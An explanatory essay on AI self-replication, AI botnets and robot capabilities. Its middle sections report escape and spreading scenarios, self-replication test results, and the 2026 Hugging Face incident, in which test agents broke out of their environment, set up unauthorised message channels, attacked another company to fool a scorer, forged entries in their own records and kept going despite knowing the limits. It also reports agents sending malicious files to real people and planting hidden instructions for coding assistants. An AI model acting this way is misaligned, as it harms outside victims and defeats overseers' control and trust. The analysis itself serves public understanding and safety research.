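Some agents run on a company's model but can switch to another company's. *Personality self-replicators* discusses agents like OpenClaw, which consist of a few text files and an open-source program that sends their requests to a model hosted elsewhere. Such an agent can copy itself by copying the text files, so it doesn't need to move hundreds of gigabytes of model weights or find a machine with AI chips. Any provider that recognises the agent can refuse to serve it, but every provider would have to refuse, and the agent could still use an open-weight model on a private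 server. The essay considers these agents a danger comparable to computer viruses and unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute described to the Associated Press how an AI system might escape its developer's control. A system willing to bend rules to reach its goals could contact a cloud company and arrange to run on hardware its developer does not control. It might pay for the service or run there without the paying customer's knowledge. It could then spread by hacking more hardware or by obtaining money, for example in Bitcoin, and Aguirre said it could not be unplugged.

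In Aguirre's scenario, the system can still be shut down, but the cloud company is the one that would have to do it. That may matter a great deal in practice, because a cloud company has little reason to investigate a customer who pays on time. But the system would first have to obtain its own weights or hand its task to an open-weight model. It would also need an account and money. A human accomplice could supply both, and nobody would need to steal an open-weight model.

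### How scarce the hardware is

The world has far more AI chips than Thickstun's remark suggests. The research institute Epoch AI estimated early in 2026 that their combined computing power exceeded that of 15 million H100s. That total had been doubling about every seven months. If that growth has continued, it is now equivalent to nearly 50 million H100s. Even 15 million H100s could hold more than a million copies of the trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte per parameter.

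Attackers lack access to these chips because most are in the data centres of a few large companies. The easiest way to get access is to rent. At the prices Air and colleagues give, a server with eight H100s, which could hold one compressed copy, costs at most $770 a day. A criminal group could easily afford that, so Hamlen's condition is not very demanding for a small operation. A thousand such servers would cost up to $770,000 a day, and an unknown customer asking for that many would attract attention. Hardware therefore limits how many agents attackers can run at once much more than whether they can run any.

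The size of the models would slow a swarm that ran on home computers but barely affect one that moved between servers. Geo News reported the sceptics' view that the models are too large to move around efficiently. Over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second, a 500 GB model would take more than two days to send, while a data centre connection 500 times as fast could send it in about seven minutes.

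### Smaller models and the open-weight lag

Better small models would further weaken the hardware argument. In October 2025, Epoch estimated that open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. In August 2025, it found that models small enough to run on one gaming graphics card matched the best models from six to twelve months earlier. Both figures come from general ability tests, and a small model that does well on those may still be worse at long hacking tasks.

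If gaming PCs stay as far behind the best models as they are now, they will be able to run models as good as today's best between June and December 2027. That overlaps with the period in Amodei's warning, which ends in September. The people who release these models cannot count on built-in safeguards either. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates models for AI laboratories and governments, said in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that "basically any strategy you Google for removing safeguards from a model works".

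### One cluster and millions of simple devices

Lee's dilemma also depends on every device in an AI botnet running AI. Michael Bailey, a botnet researcher at Georgia Tech, told Engadget that a real one would probably install a small program on each captured device and have it take instructions from elsewhere in the network. The devices would then cost as little as those in an ordinary botnet, and the attacker would need AI hardware only for the part that makes decisions.

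A small cluster might be enough for that. Suppose, for illustration, that one server produces 5,000 tokens a second and that adapting an attack to an unfamiliar kind of device takes 100,000 tokens. The server could finish more than 4,000 adaptations a day, and ordinary software could then repeat each successful attack on every device of the same kind. The computing required would therefore depend on the number of kinds of device, not the total number of devices. This is the best answer to Lee. Adapting attacks this way would also make more devices vulnerable.

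A swarm directed from a central cluster has the same weakness as older botnets, because its command centre can be found and seized. Spare clusters would help, but each one costs more money and gives investigators another place to look. Anthropic's warning that a replicator would have no central point to switch off applies to a swarm that runs on the gadgets themselves, which is slow. With present hardware, an attacker has to choose between a fast swarm directed by a strong model and a swarm with no central off switch.

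A slow swarm could still grow, but The Korea Times reported that this would depend on each compromised device infecting enough others. In practice, the swarm would have to infect devices faster than people clean them. Figures from Mirai give a rough idea of the speed required. La Nouvelle Tribune reported that when an internet provider quarantined infected customers, they cleaned up 92% of infections within 14 days, compared with 74% among customers who received no notice.

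If cleaning proceeds at a steady rate, 92% in 14 days gives δ = 0.18 in the model of a worm's spread. A replicator that would double every four days without cleaning has a β of 0.17, so it would die out. One that would double every two days would keep growing, but only about half as fast as it would without cleaning. At the slower rate of cleaning, any replicator that doubled at least once a week would survive. Anthropic expects a doubling time of "days", so the response of internet providers could decide the outcome. Providers could look for the large files that, as Stanciuc noted, the replicator would send between devices that do not normally communicate. But many providers may do nothing, and an AI replicator might be harder to remove than Mirai, which disappeared when the owner restarted the device.

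### Tests of self-replication

Thickstun told the Associated Press that fears of a takeover would feel more realistic if there were theoretical evidence that a model could replicate itself on other systems. Researchers had already been looking for such evidence. In 2024 METR described a "rogue replication" threat, in which agents acquire resources, copy themselves and evade shutdown. At that time nobody had shown a model doing all three.

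The results since then are easy to misread because people use "self-replication" for several different achievements. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines it strictly, as an agent putting a complete, working replica of itself on another machine without human supervision. The replica must include the agent's weights, its application code and the software it needs to run.

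The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) first tested the skills needed for self-replication separately. Its benchmark RepliBench (2025), by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, has 86 tasks in 20 groups, which cover obtaining resources, getting hold of model weights, installing a copy on new hardware and keeping it running for a long time. Five leading models did well on many tasks, but the researchers concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups. Models were fairly good at renting computing power but poor at passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last.

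AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that models' success rate on the institute's self-replication tests rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025. The institute cautioned that these tests were simplified and controlled. In real conditions, a model would have to complete several of the steps in sequence without being detected, and AISI did not think models could do this yet. For example, a model with a 60% chance of success at each of four independent steps would complete all four only 13% of the time.

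In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, tested the steps together. They instructed models to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and install a working copy of an AI model on it. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests. Some models refused in some runs, so the table gives results with and without refusals.

| Model | Model it copied | Successes, refusals excluded | Successes, all runs |
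|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (73%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
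| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |

Claude Opus 4.6's 81% success rate does not meet the strict definition of self-replication, because Claude and GPT models cannot reach their own weights and instead installed a copy of Qwen, an open-weight model. The open-weight models did copy themselves, and one with 27 billion parameters matched GPT-5.4's result while running on a single chip with 80 GB of memory. Each of these results comes from fewer than 50 runs, so the true rates may differ considerably.

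The 27-billion-parameter model also completed a chain, copying itself from one machine in Canada to servers in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers gave it one prompt at the start and did not intervene again. This was a demonstration, so it gives little indication of how often a chain would succeed. In separate tests of the 122-billion-parameter model, the success rate fell from 19% on the first server to 9% on the second and 6% on the third. If each stage allowed only one attempt, a chain of three would succeed about once in a thousand tries. A real attacker could retry, but repeated attempts would give defenders more chances to notice.

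Palisade's servers were easy targets because each had one simple weakness and none of the defences a company would normally have. The researchers also told the model which server to attack. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, compared such test environments to "soft jelly", Futurism reported, and thought the results might look far less frightening in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at HIM Business School, described the result as "more a worm with a planner attached". That seems fair, but people who fear an AI botnet have in mind a worm that can plan.

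Another experiment had a similar result. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described an AI worm that found weaknesses about 80% of the time, exploited them about 53% of the time and then copied itself, with the help of ready-made tools, in 88% of cases. Its overall success rate was about 37%.

In October, Anthropic tested whether the open-weight model GLM-5.2 could spread through a network of eight simulated Android devices. It reached all eight in four of five trials, La Nouvelle Tribune reported. The devices required no password, and Anthropic called the result an upper bound on real-world success. According to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026), GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server throughout and installed a much smaller model on each device. If so, the test showed that a large model can spread a small one, which is closer to the botnet Bailey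 describes than to a model copying itself. Bailey called the term self-replicating "somewhat of a misnomer" for what Anthropic had done.

Palisade's chain had already supplied the evidence Thickstun asked for, four months before he asked. He had imagined a model that reappears in Russia each time somebody shuts it down elsewhere. In Palisade's tests, a fairly small model copied itself across three continents on its own, though the researchers had rented the servers and left them open to attack. His objection about hardware still applies to the smartest models, none of which copied itself in these tests, but it applies much less to open-weight models that run on one chip.

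The least tested step is finding servers to spread to. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding servers with suitable chips that current open-weight models can reach and break into. Only a small share of internet servers have such chips. This obstacle shrinks as models get smaller. Canal thought Anthropic's forecast of the end of 2026 for small models was a little early and would have guessed the summer of 2027.

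## Whether AI agents act against people of their own accord

Even a swarm with plenty of hardware would need a reason to build a botnet. A criminal or a government could supply one. People who fear an uprising expect the agents to start on their own, but a harmful act does not by itself show that this has happened, because an AI agent can harm people in at least four ways:

1. It carries out a harmful order.
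2. It carries out a harmless order by harmful means.
3. It repeats behaviour that its training rewarded, in a setting where that behaviour does damage.
4. It pursues a lasting aim of its own against people.

Only agents with a lasting aim against people would be rising up, though any of the four could produce a botnet.

The most familiar danger is that people will order AI systems to do harm. Anthony Aguirre told the Associated Press that an AI system might have no clear motive to hack a hospital, but that someone seeking a ransom or a geopolitical advantage could easily use one to attack critical infrastructure.

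Moshe Vardi gave CBS News the examples of an AI system that tests security by breaking it and an agent told to "collect data" that breaks into websites to get data it could not otherwise obtain. Both would be following harmless orders. Vardi attributes such behavior to AI's lack of the common sense that lets people understand the unstated assumptions behind an instruction.

Training can cause harm in a less obvious way. Developers score a model's attempts at a task and adjust the model to make whatever earned a high score more likely. If the model earned the score by cheating, cheating becomes more likely too. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it is central to the dispute over what happened at Hugging Face.

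### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and bring back a short piece of data, called a flag, as proof. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. It was also not running the systems that monitor its models' written reasoning. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any model, and some may have no solution.

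OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to leave each other messages. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Agents also got out of the test environment and onto the internet, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of its servers and copied a limited amount of private data before the company locked them out on 13 July. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

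METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym, and they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag and fail them for cheating. Early accounts, including Fortune (2026), had explained the attack as a search for answers to the test.

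METR used AI tools to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The tools classified 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail, and OpenAI's account gives more weight to the search for solutions. The attack was pointless in either case because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent got the flag. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

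The agents showed little sign of hostility to people. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". When one agent asked the others whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person. METR found that agents rarely wrote about deceiving humans, and then only in minor ways.

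But the agents also knew the rules. Their instructions limited them to the specified flaw, and many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One gave this reason for carrying on: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Vardi's explanation doesn't fit this case well, because the agents could state the assumption they were violating but rarely stopped. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, none of which did.

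The agents also developed a way to make their records show one command while they ran another. At least 96 of the transcripts contain such false entries. Those METR noticed were all small, obvious tests, and the agents said they meant to fool the scorer. But a person reading the transcripts would have seen the same false entries, and METR could not rule out having missed subtler ones.

Most of this evidence about motive comes from reasoning the models wrote as they worked, which is useful but doesn't always match what determines their behaviour.

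### The dispute over "rogue"

Amodei described the agents as "a fanatically devoted collective", according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*. He wrote that they had attacked targets unrelated to their task and sacrificed themselves for the group, and that a more capable swarm could have caused a catastrophe.

METR's findings support part of this description. Some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own chance of passing, because the results might help other agents. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part in it.

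"Fanatically" is harder to justify. Many of the agents that sacrificed themselves had already seen a flag they were not supposed to have, and believed the scorer would fail them anyway. One of them reasoned that its "own utility" was perhaps "already near zero", so it would lose little by giving up its run. The collective was also less united than Amodei's description implies. Agents ignored each other's requests to pause, and a few refused to take part because they judged the attack unethical.

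Vishal Misra explained the incident differently. "AI agents did exactly what they were trained to do," he told the Associated Press, adding that they communicated because they had been rewarded for communicating. OpenAI's investigation largely supports him. In one training task, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where OpenAI kept the original, copied it and received a high score. OpenAI found that such cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the research model.

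Unauthorised communication between agents developed in a similar way. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official messaging tool. On 12 May, an agent without access to that tool needed a missing file, so it left a note asking any agent that found the file to upload it. Other agents began leaving notes too. Training then reinforced the use of improvised channels, and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication became much more common during one training run.

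But Misra's "exactly" is too strong, because nobody had rewarded these agents for attacking another company. They extended habits learned in training to a situation their developer had not foreseen, and people worry that more capable agents will do the same. Explaining the behavior by training also doesn't rule out that the agents had an aim of their own, since any aim an AI model has, even a hostile one, must come from its training in some way.

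Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade's charge of negligence is also well supported. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had failed to act on several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, security staff traced unusual network activity to ExploitGym agents but advised that there was no need to stop the test. The agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, and OpenAI restarted its hacking tests three days later.

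Negligence explains why nobody stopped the agents, but not why they attacked. A careless company could lose control of its agents just as easily whether they were hostile or trying to pass a test. So Guerrero-Saade and Amodei can both be right, except where Guerrero-Saade treats negligence and AI going rogue as competing explanations.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "rogue". The agents clearly went rogue in the sense of acting outside the limits a developer had set, and many of them wrote that they were doing so, but nobody has shown that they pursued an agenda of their own against people.

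The agents went some way towards having their own agenda. They adopted goals from each other that no person had given them, such as collecting credentials that might be useful to the group. The agent that started the message board passed its findings to another with a larger budget, so some of the work could continue after its own run ended. But most of these shared goals were aimed at passing a test, and none that METR described was directed against people.

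### What evidence would decide, and whether it matters to a victim

Developers could test Misra's explanation by retraining the model without the examples that rewarded cheating and unauthorised communication. If the attacks and improvised messages then disappeared, his explanation would look right. Otherwise, something more general would be driving them. The Decoder reported that METR wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents and remove parts of the data to see how the model's behaviour changes.

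An easier experiment would be to tell the agents truthfully that the scorer will accept a flag however they got it. Agents trying only to pass would submit their flags and stop. If the agents kept collecting credentials for the group, Amodei's description would be much more plausible. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from the 198 unsolved ones, which suggests, but does not prove, that most agents would stop.

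In related preliminary tests, OpenAI gave the agents the system instructions and software it uses in its public products, and their tendency to attack outside infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. This is evidence against a settled aim, which should not depend so heavily on instructions, though an agent hiding such an aim might also behave better under stricter ones. The reduction may not be enough. A hundredfold drop would have left about seven of the 700 attackers in July, and a single agent found both the Hugging Face credentials that started that attack and the first way into the company's servers.

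The investigation could not settle the most important question because its agreed scope excluded both how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances. The scope also covered events only up to 13 July, although agents continued to attack OpenAI's own systems until the company noticed on 19 July.

During an attack, the attacker's motive makes little difference to the victim. Hugging Face had to shut out the agents and replace stolen credentials whatever they were after. The motive matters more for what happens next. Most of the agents had stopped running on 12 July, probably because some outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face then cut off the rest. METR quoted three agents that noticed they had lost access. Two decided to wait, and one told the others that its credential no longer worked. Agents with a lasting aim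 against the company would have had a reason to prepare a hidden way back in.

Prevention also depends on the agents' motive. OpenAI says it is now training agents to recognise a broken task and stop, which should help if impossible tasks were the problem. This training would do much less against agents that wanted to cause damage, because they could stop when they expected to be tested and attack later.

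### Other tests that reached real people

Within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, AI agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet during a hacking test at AISI, the UK government's institute. Its researchers ran agents 122 times on hacking challenges from 25 to 28 July. In 10 runs (about 8%), agents took a total of 19 such actions, some against real people and organisations.

The 8% rate is a poor guide to AI agents in general. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reported that AISI tested seven models and that 17 of the 19 actions came from one, Anthropic's Mythos 5. The other two occurred in a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the remaining five models produced none. AISI had also deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' safety filters. Unlike OpenAI's agents, these did not have to break out of anything, so the rate doesn't measure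 how often they could have done so. It also doesn't apply to ordinary use, where few people set an agent a hacking challenge with the filters off.

The agents' actions are more worrying than how often they occurred. The agents sent malicious files to real people and planted hidden instructions meant to manipulate AI coding systems. They also left behind accounts and materials that later agents could reuse. AISI called one sequence of actions by Mythos 5 its clearest example yet of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. The Hugging Face agents had vetoed a single polite email, but evidently not every model shows that restraint.

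Even so, the actions do not show that the model intended to harm people. According to the institute's technical paper, which Willison quoted, the attempts failed and caused no known harm. AISI was also uncertain how far the model recognised that its targets were real. An agent that mistakes a real person for part of an exercise is dangerous even though it has not turned against people.

The security specialist Bruce Schneier calls this sort of conduct "genie behavior", a term he applied to AISI's findings in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). The term fits an agent that fulfils a request in a way the person never wanted, as genies do in stories, whether or not the agent has any wish of its own.

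Tom's Guide reported that Amodei acknowledged in his essay that incidents like the one at Hugging Face, but less severe, had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. The incident that Anthropic overlooked from January until at least August also occurred during a hacking test, in which Claude had internet access.

Such incidents may be weak evidence about motive. If a developer tells a model to attack a practice network and accidentally connects it to the internet, the model may attack a real company while following its instructions. But these incidents are evidence against the idea that the Hugging Face incident was a freak accident at one company. The Associated Press reports that OpenAI disclosed a separate case in which its agents used a public wiki as a message board.

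### Stories about machines that want to survive

Amanda Gefter thinks people read too much into episodes like these. In *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026), she argues that stories about AI developing a will to survive, seizing resources and manipulating people reveal more about us than about language models.

One of Gefter's examples is a story that the historian Yuval Noah Harari has told on television. In his account, OpenAI's GPT-4 could not solve a visual puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, so it hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it replied that it had a vision impairment. Gefter calls this version wildly misleading. The exchange was part of an experiment at the Alignment Research Center, and a researcher there used TaskRabbit on the model's behalf. GPT-4 did produce the lie, but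 it did not seek out someone to deceive on its own.

Her warning applies to the Hugging Face transcripts too. Agents wrote "OH MY GOD!" when they found the message board and discussed whether to accept "permadeath". Models learn to write from human text, which includes a lot of fiction about teams, sacrifices and machines that rebel. An agent may use the language of loyalty or fear without feeling either, because people use it in similar situations. Words like "fanatically devoted" attribute a human motive that can't be established from the transcripts.

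An agent doesn't need a will to survive to do what the stories describe. Several of the agents in July deliberately risked ending their own runs, which a machine bent on survival would be unlikely to do. They still took other people's credentials and servers because these might help them pass a test. METR classified 66 of the 100 agents it examined as having a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. Access and computing power are useful for almost any task, so agents could build a botnet just to complete one, without any feelings about people.

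## What robot bodies can and cannot do

An AI botnet could do its damage through existing computers, but a robot uprising would also need bodies that can reach people, get past obstacles and keep working afterwards. Robots have improved since 2012, much faster at some things than at others. Back then, their clumsiness was a very good reason to dismiss an uprising, and it is still the reason people usually give.

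### If every machine attacked at once

Randall Munroe, who draws the web comic *xkcd*, worked on robots at NASA after college. In 2012 a reader asked him how long humanity would last in a robot apocalypse. In Munroe's *Robot Apocalypse*, every existing machine suddenly tries to attack people, with no new technology. The scenario assumes the machines have a motive and a common purpose, which leaves only the question of what their bodies could do.

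In an uprising, experimental laboratory robots would charge at the door and fall over. Those able to work a doorknob would struggle to cross the rubber strip on the threshold. Hours later, most would have got no farther than nearby bathrooms, where they would mistake paper towel dispensers for people and attack them. Phones could run up credit card bills and make piercing noises, but they can move only by vibrating.

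Cars are heavy enough to kill, but most are parked at any given moment. In 2012 few could sense where they were going, so they would have hit far more trees than people. Munroe estimated that roughly ten million cars would be moving on American roads when the revolt began. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year at an average of about 30 miles an hour, which makes 100 billion hours of driving, spread over the 8,760 hours in a year. The occupants of those cars would be in danger, but drivers would still have a parking brake and a steering wheel with a mechanical link to the wheels. Munroe expected the cars to cause many casualties but not to decide the outcome.

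Factory arms are the largest robots, but they are bolted to the floor, so people could escape them by stepping out of reach. Bomb-disposal robots can travel, but there are few of them and most are in storage. Munroe thought a couple of firefighters could subdue even an armed prototype within seconds. The roboticists Aylett and Vargas point out in *Why there won't be a robot uprising any time soon* that bomb-disposal robots also rely on the skill of a human operator, who controls them remotely. Reprogramming one to attack would not give it the ability to find people.

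Military drones come closest to the machines in *The Terminator*. In an uprising, they would be dangerous until they ran out of fuel and missiles, which would happen quickly, and many would never get out of their hangars.

The deadliest attack on Munroe's list, with nuclear weapons, would not require robot bodies. People have to turn the keys, but computers carry the orders and display the information those people act on. Compromised computers could give them false orders or information, and Munroe was sure that some would obey. He found hope only in the machines' interest in surviving, since a nuclear explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse that destroys electronics. That is much weaker protection than a closed door offers against a clumsy robot.

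Three years later, a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, seemed to confirm what he had written about doors. Robots had to get out of a car, enter a building, climb stairs, turn a valve and cut a hole in a wall. Many fell over. Most teams could not get their robots out of a parked car, according to an essay that Scientific American republished as *System Crashes Will Forestall the Robot Apocalypse*. The essay advised anyone chased by a two-legged robot to enter a room and close the door. The South Korean institute KAIST won the $2 million prize with a robot that could kneel and roll on wheels instead of walking.

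The essay also said that people mistakenly expect a robot that can run to be able to open a door and tie a shoe, because a person who can run can usually do both. Engineers generally build machines to do one thing, and success at that thing tells us little about what else the machine can do.

### Walking, balance and doors

In February 2018, Boston Dynamics released a video of a four-legged robot using its arm to open a door and hold it for another robot. Munroe drew a comic about it the next day, and fans noted in explain xkcd's *Robots* that the video seemed to undercut his earlier reassurance about doors. One of them added that the door had a lever handle, which is easier to open than a round knob.

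Robots have improved even more at running. At Beijing's first half-marathon for humanoids, in April 2025, operators had to guide the robots throughout the race, according to *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026). Only six of about 20 robots finished, and the winner took 2 hours 40 minutes. A year later, a robot from the phone company Honor navigated on its own and finished in 50 minutes 26 seconds, according to ECNS's *Humanoid robot surpasses human half-marathon world record in Beijing* (2026). The human record is 57 minutes 20 seconds.

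More than 100 teams took part in 2026, and about 40% of them let their robots navigate alone. To encourage this, the organisers multiplied the finishing times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2, which decided the race. Mint's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, posts time faster than human world record* (2026) reports that another Honor robot finished in 48 minutes 19 seconds under remote control, which the rule turned into nearly 58 minutes.

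But the winner had human help. It hit a barricade and fell during the final sprint, and continued only after staff made adjustments, according to ECNS's *Honor robots claim top 3 spots at Beijing half-marathon* (2026). One well-known maker's robot was taken away on a stretcher. The course included turns, obstacles and uneven ground, and BGR's *A Humanoid Robot From China Beat The World's Half-Marathon Record* (2026) noted that the rules let teams pick up robots that crashed.

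Humanoids ran even faster over short distances at Beijing's robot games in August. Global Times' *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (2026) reported that one ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's 9.58, then lost its balance and crashed hard. Industry insiders and participants quoted in People's Daily Online's *Games close, China’s humanoid robots race on* (2026) said robots were becoming more autonomous. Much of this coverage comes from Chinese state media, which have a reason to celebrate Chinese robots, but they reported falls as well as records.

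On a clear road, a person can no longer count on outrunning the best humanoids. Buildings are harder for them to move through, and a race on a fairly even road with no closed doors is poor evidence of how a robot would manage a narrow staircase or a floor covered in toys. Aylett and Vargas wrote that real robots fall downstairs and hit walls "all too often". *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) says that even outdoors, a strong wind might knock over an advanced humanoid.

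Robots that do household tasks also move much more slowly than the racers. In July 2026 Google DeepMind announced a model that could control a whole humanoid, including its legs and fingers. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a robot called Apollo 2 walking to a table, picking up a watering can and putting it in a bin on a low shelf. Parada acknowledged that the robots still needed to move faster. An uprising would need robots that combine the Honor robot's speed with Apollo 2's handling skills, but those two are different machines running different software.

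### Hands

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus in May 2026 for *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?* that humanoids could do backflips and run a half-marathon faster than a person but still couldn't use their hands to tie a sneaker or chop vegetables. At a robotics conference he had just attended in China, about 80% of some 3,000 people at a debate voted against the idea that humanoids would replace most human workers by 2050.

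Goldberg's shoelace example soon looked weaker. The July model could tie knots and seal a ziplock bag with Apollo 2's five-fingered hands. By November its successor could tie a bow on a gift box and move liquid with a pipette. Parada announced this version in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), and her company tested it on more than 200 tasks.

Google DeepMind also tried the new model in two working Mercedes-Benz factories, one in Hungary and one in Germany. Apollo 2 took metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and placed them on trays in the order each vehicle needed. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reported that the robot succeeded 96% of the time, in what the company called a pilot test. Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, said that eliminating the last 4% of failures would be difficult, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version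 for robots*.

Other results varied much more by task. Dutchcowboys' *Gemini Robotics 2* reported that a robot hand running the July model unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but succeeded in only 36% of attempts to screw one in. Screwing a bulb in is harder because the threads have to be lined up first, which people do largely by feel. A robot with simple two-fingered grippers did better at precise work, fitting parts into place in 89.6% of attempts.

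None of this amounts to general dexterity. Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'* noted in July that Google had trained the model specifically for every task in its demonstration video. Even in November, Parada said that developers had to choose between the highest accuracy at particular jobs and the ability to do many jobs. Goldberg's examples are going out of date faster than his general claim, because a robot that has learned to tie a bow may still be unable to open a jar.

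### Why moving is easier to learn than handling objects

Developers can do most of a robot's walking training in simulation. They build a virtual copy of the robot and have it try to walk an enormous number of times, rewarding it for moving forward without falling. Then they transfer what it learned to the real machine. This works because walking depends mainly on things engineers can measure, such as the weight of the robot's limbs and the strength of its motors. The robot also touches the world mostly with its feet, and it can often correct a small mistake on its next step.

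Simulation is much less reliable for handling objects. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, Goldberg (2025) explained that a gripper and an object touch at edges and surfaces that keep changing as they move. Materials bend slightly, and friction depends on roughness too fine to see. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. A robot trained in a convincing simulation can therefore still learn movements that fail in a real kitchen.

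Developers could instead train robots on real movements, but they have recorded very few. Goldberg reported that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large AI model. A robot needs video matched with the commands that moved its motors, and the largest such collection held about one year's worth. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people using their hands, but researchers cannot yet extract finger movements from it precisely enough to train robots.

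Goldberg calculated that gathering as much data as a language model uses would take 100,000 years at the 2025 rate of collection. This shows the size of the gap, but it is a poor forecast because the rate is unlikely to stay the same. Starting from the 2025 rate, developers would collect that much in about 17 years if they doubled the annual amount every year, or in about six years if they multiplied it by ten every year. Nobody knows whether robots need as much data as language models do.

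Goldberg expects general-purpose robots eventually. He wants companies to start by putting simpler robots to work, using traditional engineering alongside AI, and to learn from the data those robots produce. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, collected 22 years' worth of data from its parcel-sorting machines in four years. He has a commercial interest in this approach, but Ambi's experience also shows how quickly data can accumulate once robots are in commercial use.

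Rodney Brooks, whose companies have built robots from the Roomba vacuum cleaner to factory humanoids, thinks developers are collecting the wrong data. In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argued that videos of people's hands leave out most of what makes hands skilful. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with around 1,000 at the tip of each finger. He described an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she needed four times as long, although she could still see the match.

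Brooks also argues that speech recognition and image labelling succeeded partly because engineers already knew how to record sound and pictures while keeping what matters to a listener or viewer. Nobody has an equivalent way to record touch and play it back. He concluded that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Six months earlier, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, had told journalists that general-purpose humanoids were "a few-years-away problem", according to Scientific American.

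Both men have a commercial interest in the question. Nvidia makes chips for robots, while Brooks's current company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoids for investors' money. Most researchers, including Brooks, did not expect a machine to become fluent in language by learning from text alone, without any experience of the things words refer to. He partly concedes that this precedent counts against him. Robots could become dexterous in a similarly unexpected way. Google describes its July model as turning vision and language into movement, and the model still tied knots, though it had trouble with the light bulb, as Brooks would have predicted.

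### Reliability

A robot that can do something once may still be useless for a long job. Rachman and colleagues give the example of a robot that moves as intended 99% of the time. If it makes 10,000 movements a day, it makes 100 mistakes. Some of those may be harmless, but a single one could kill a hospital patient.

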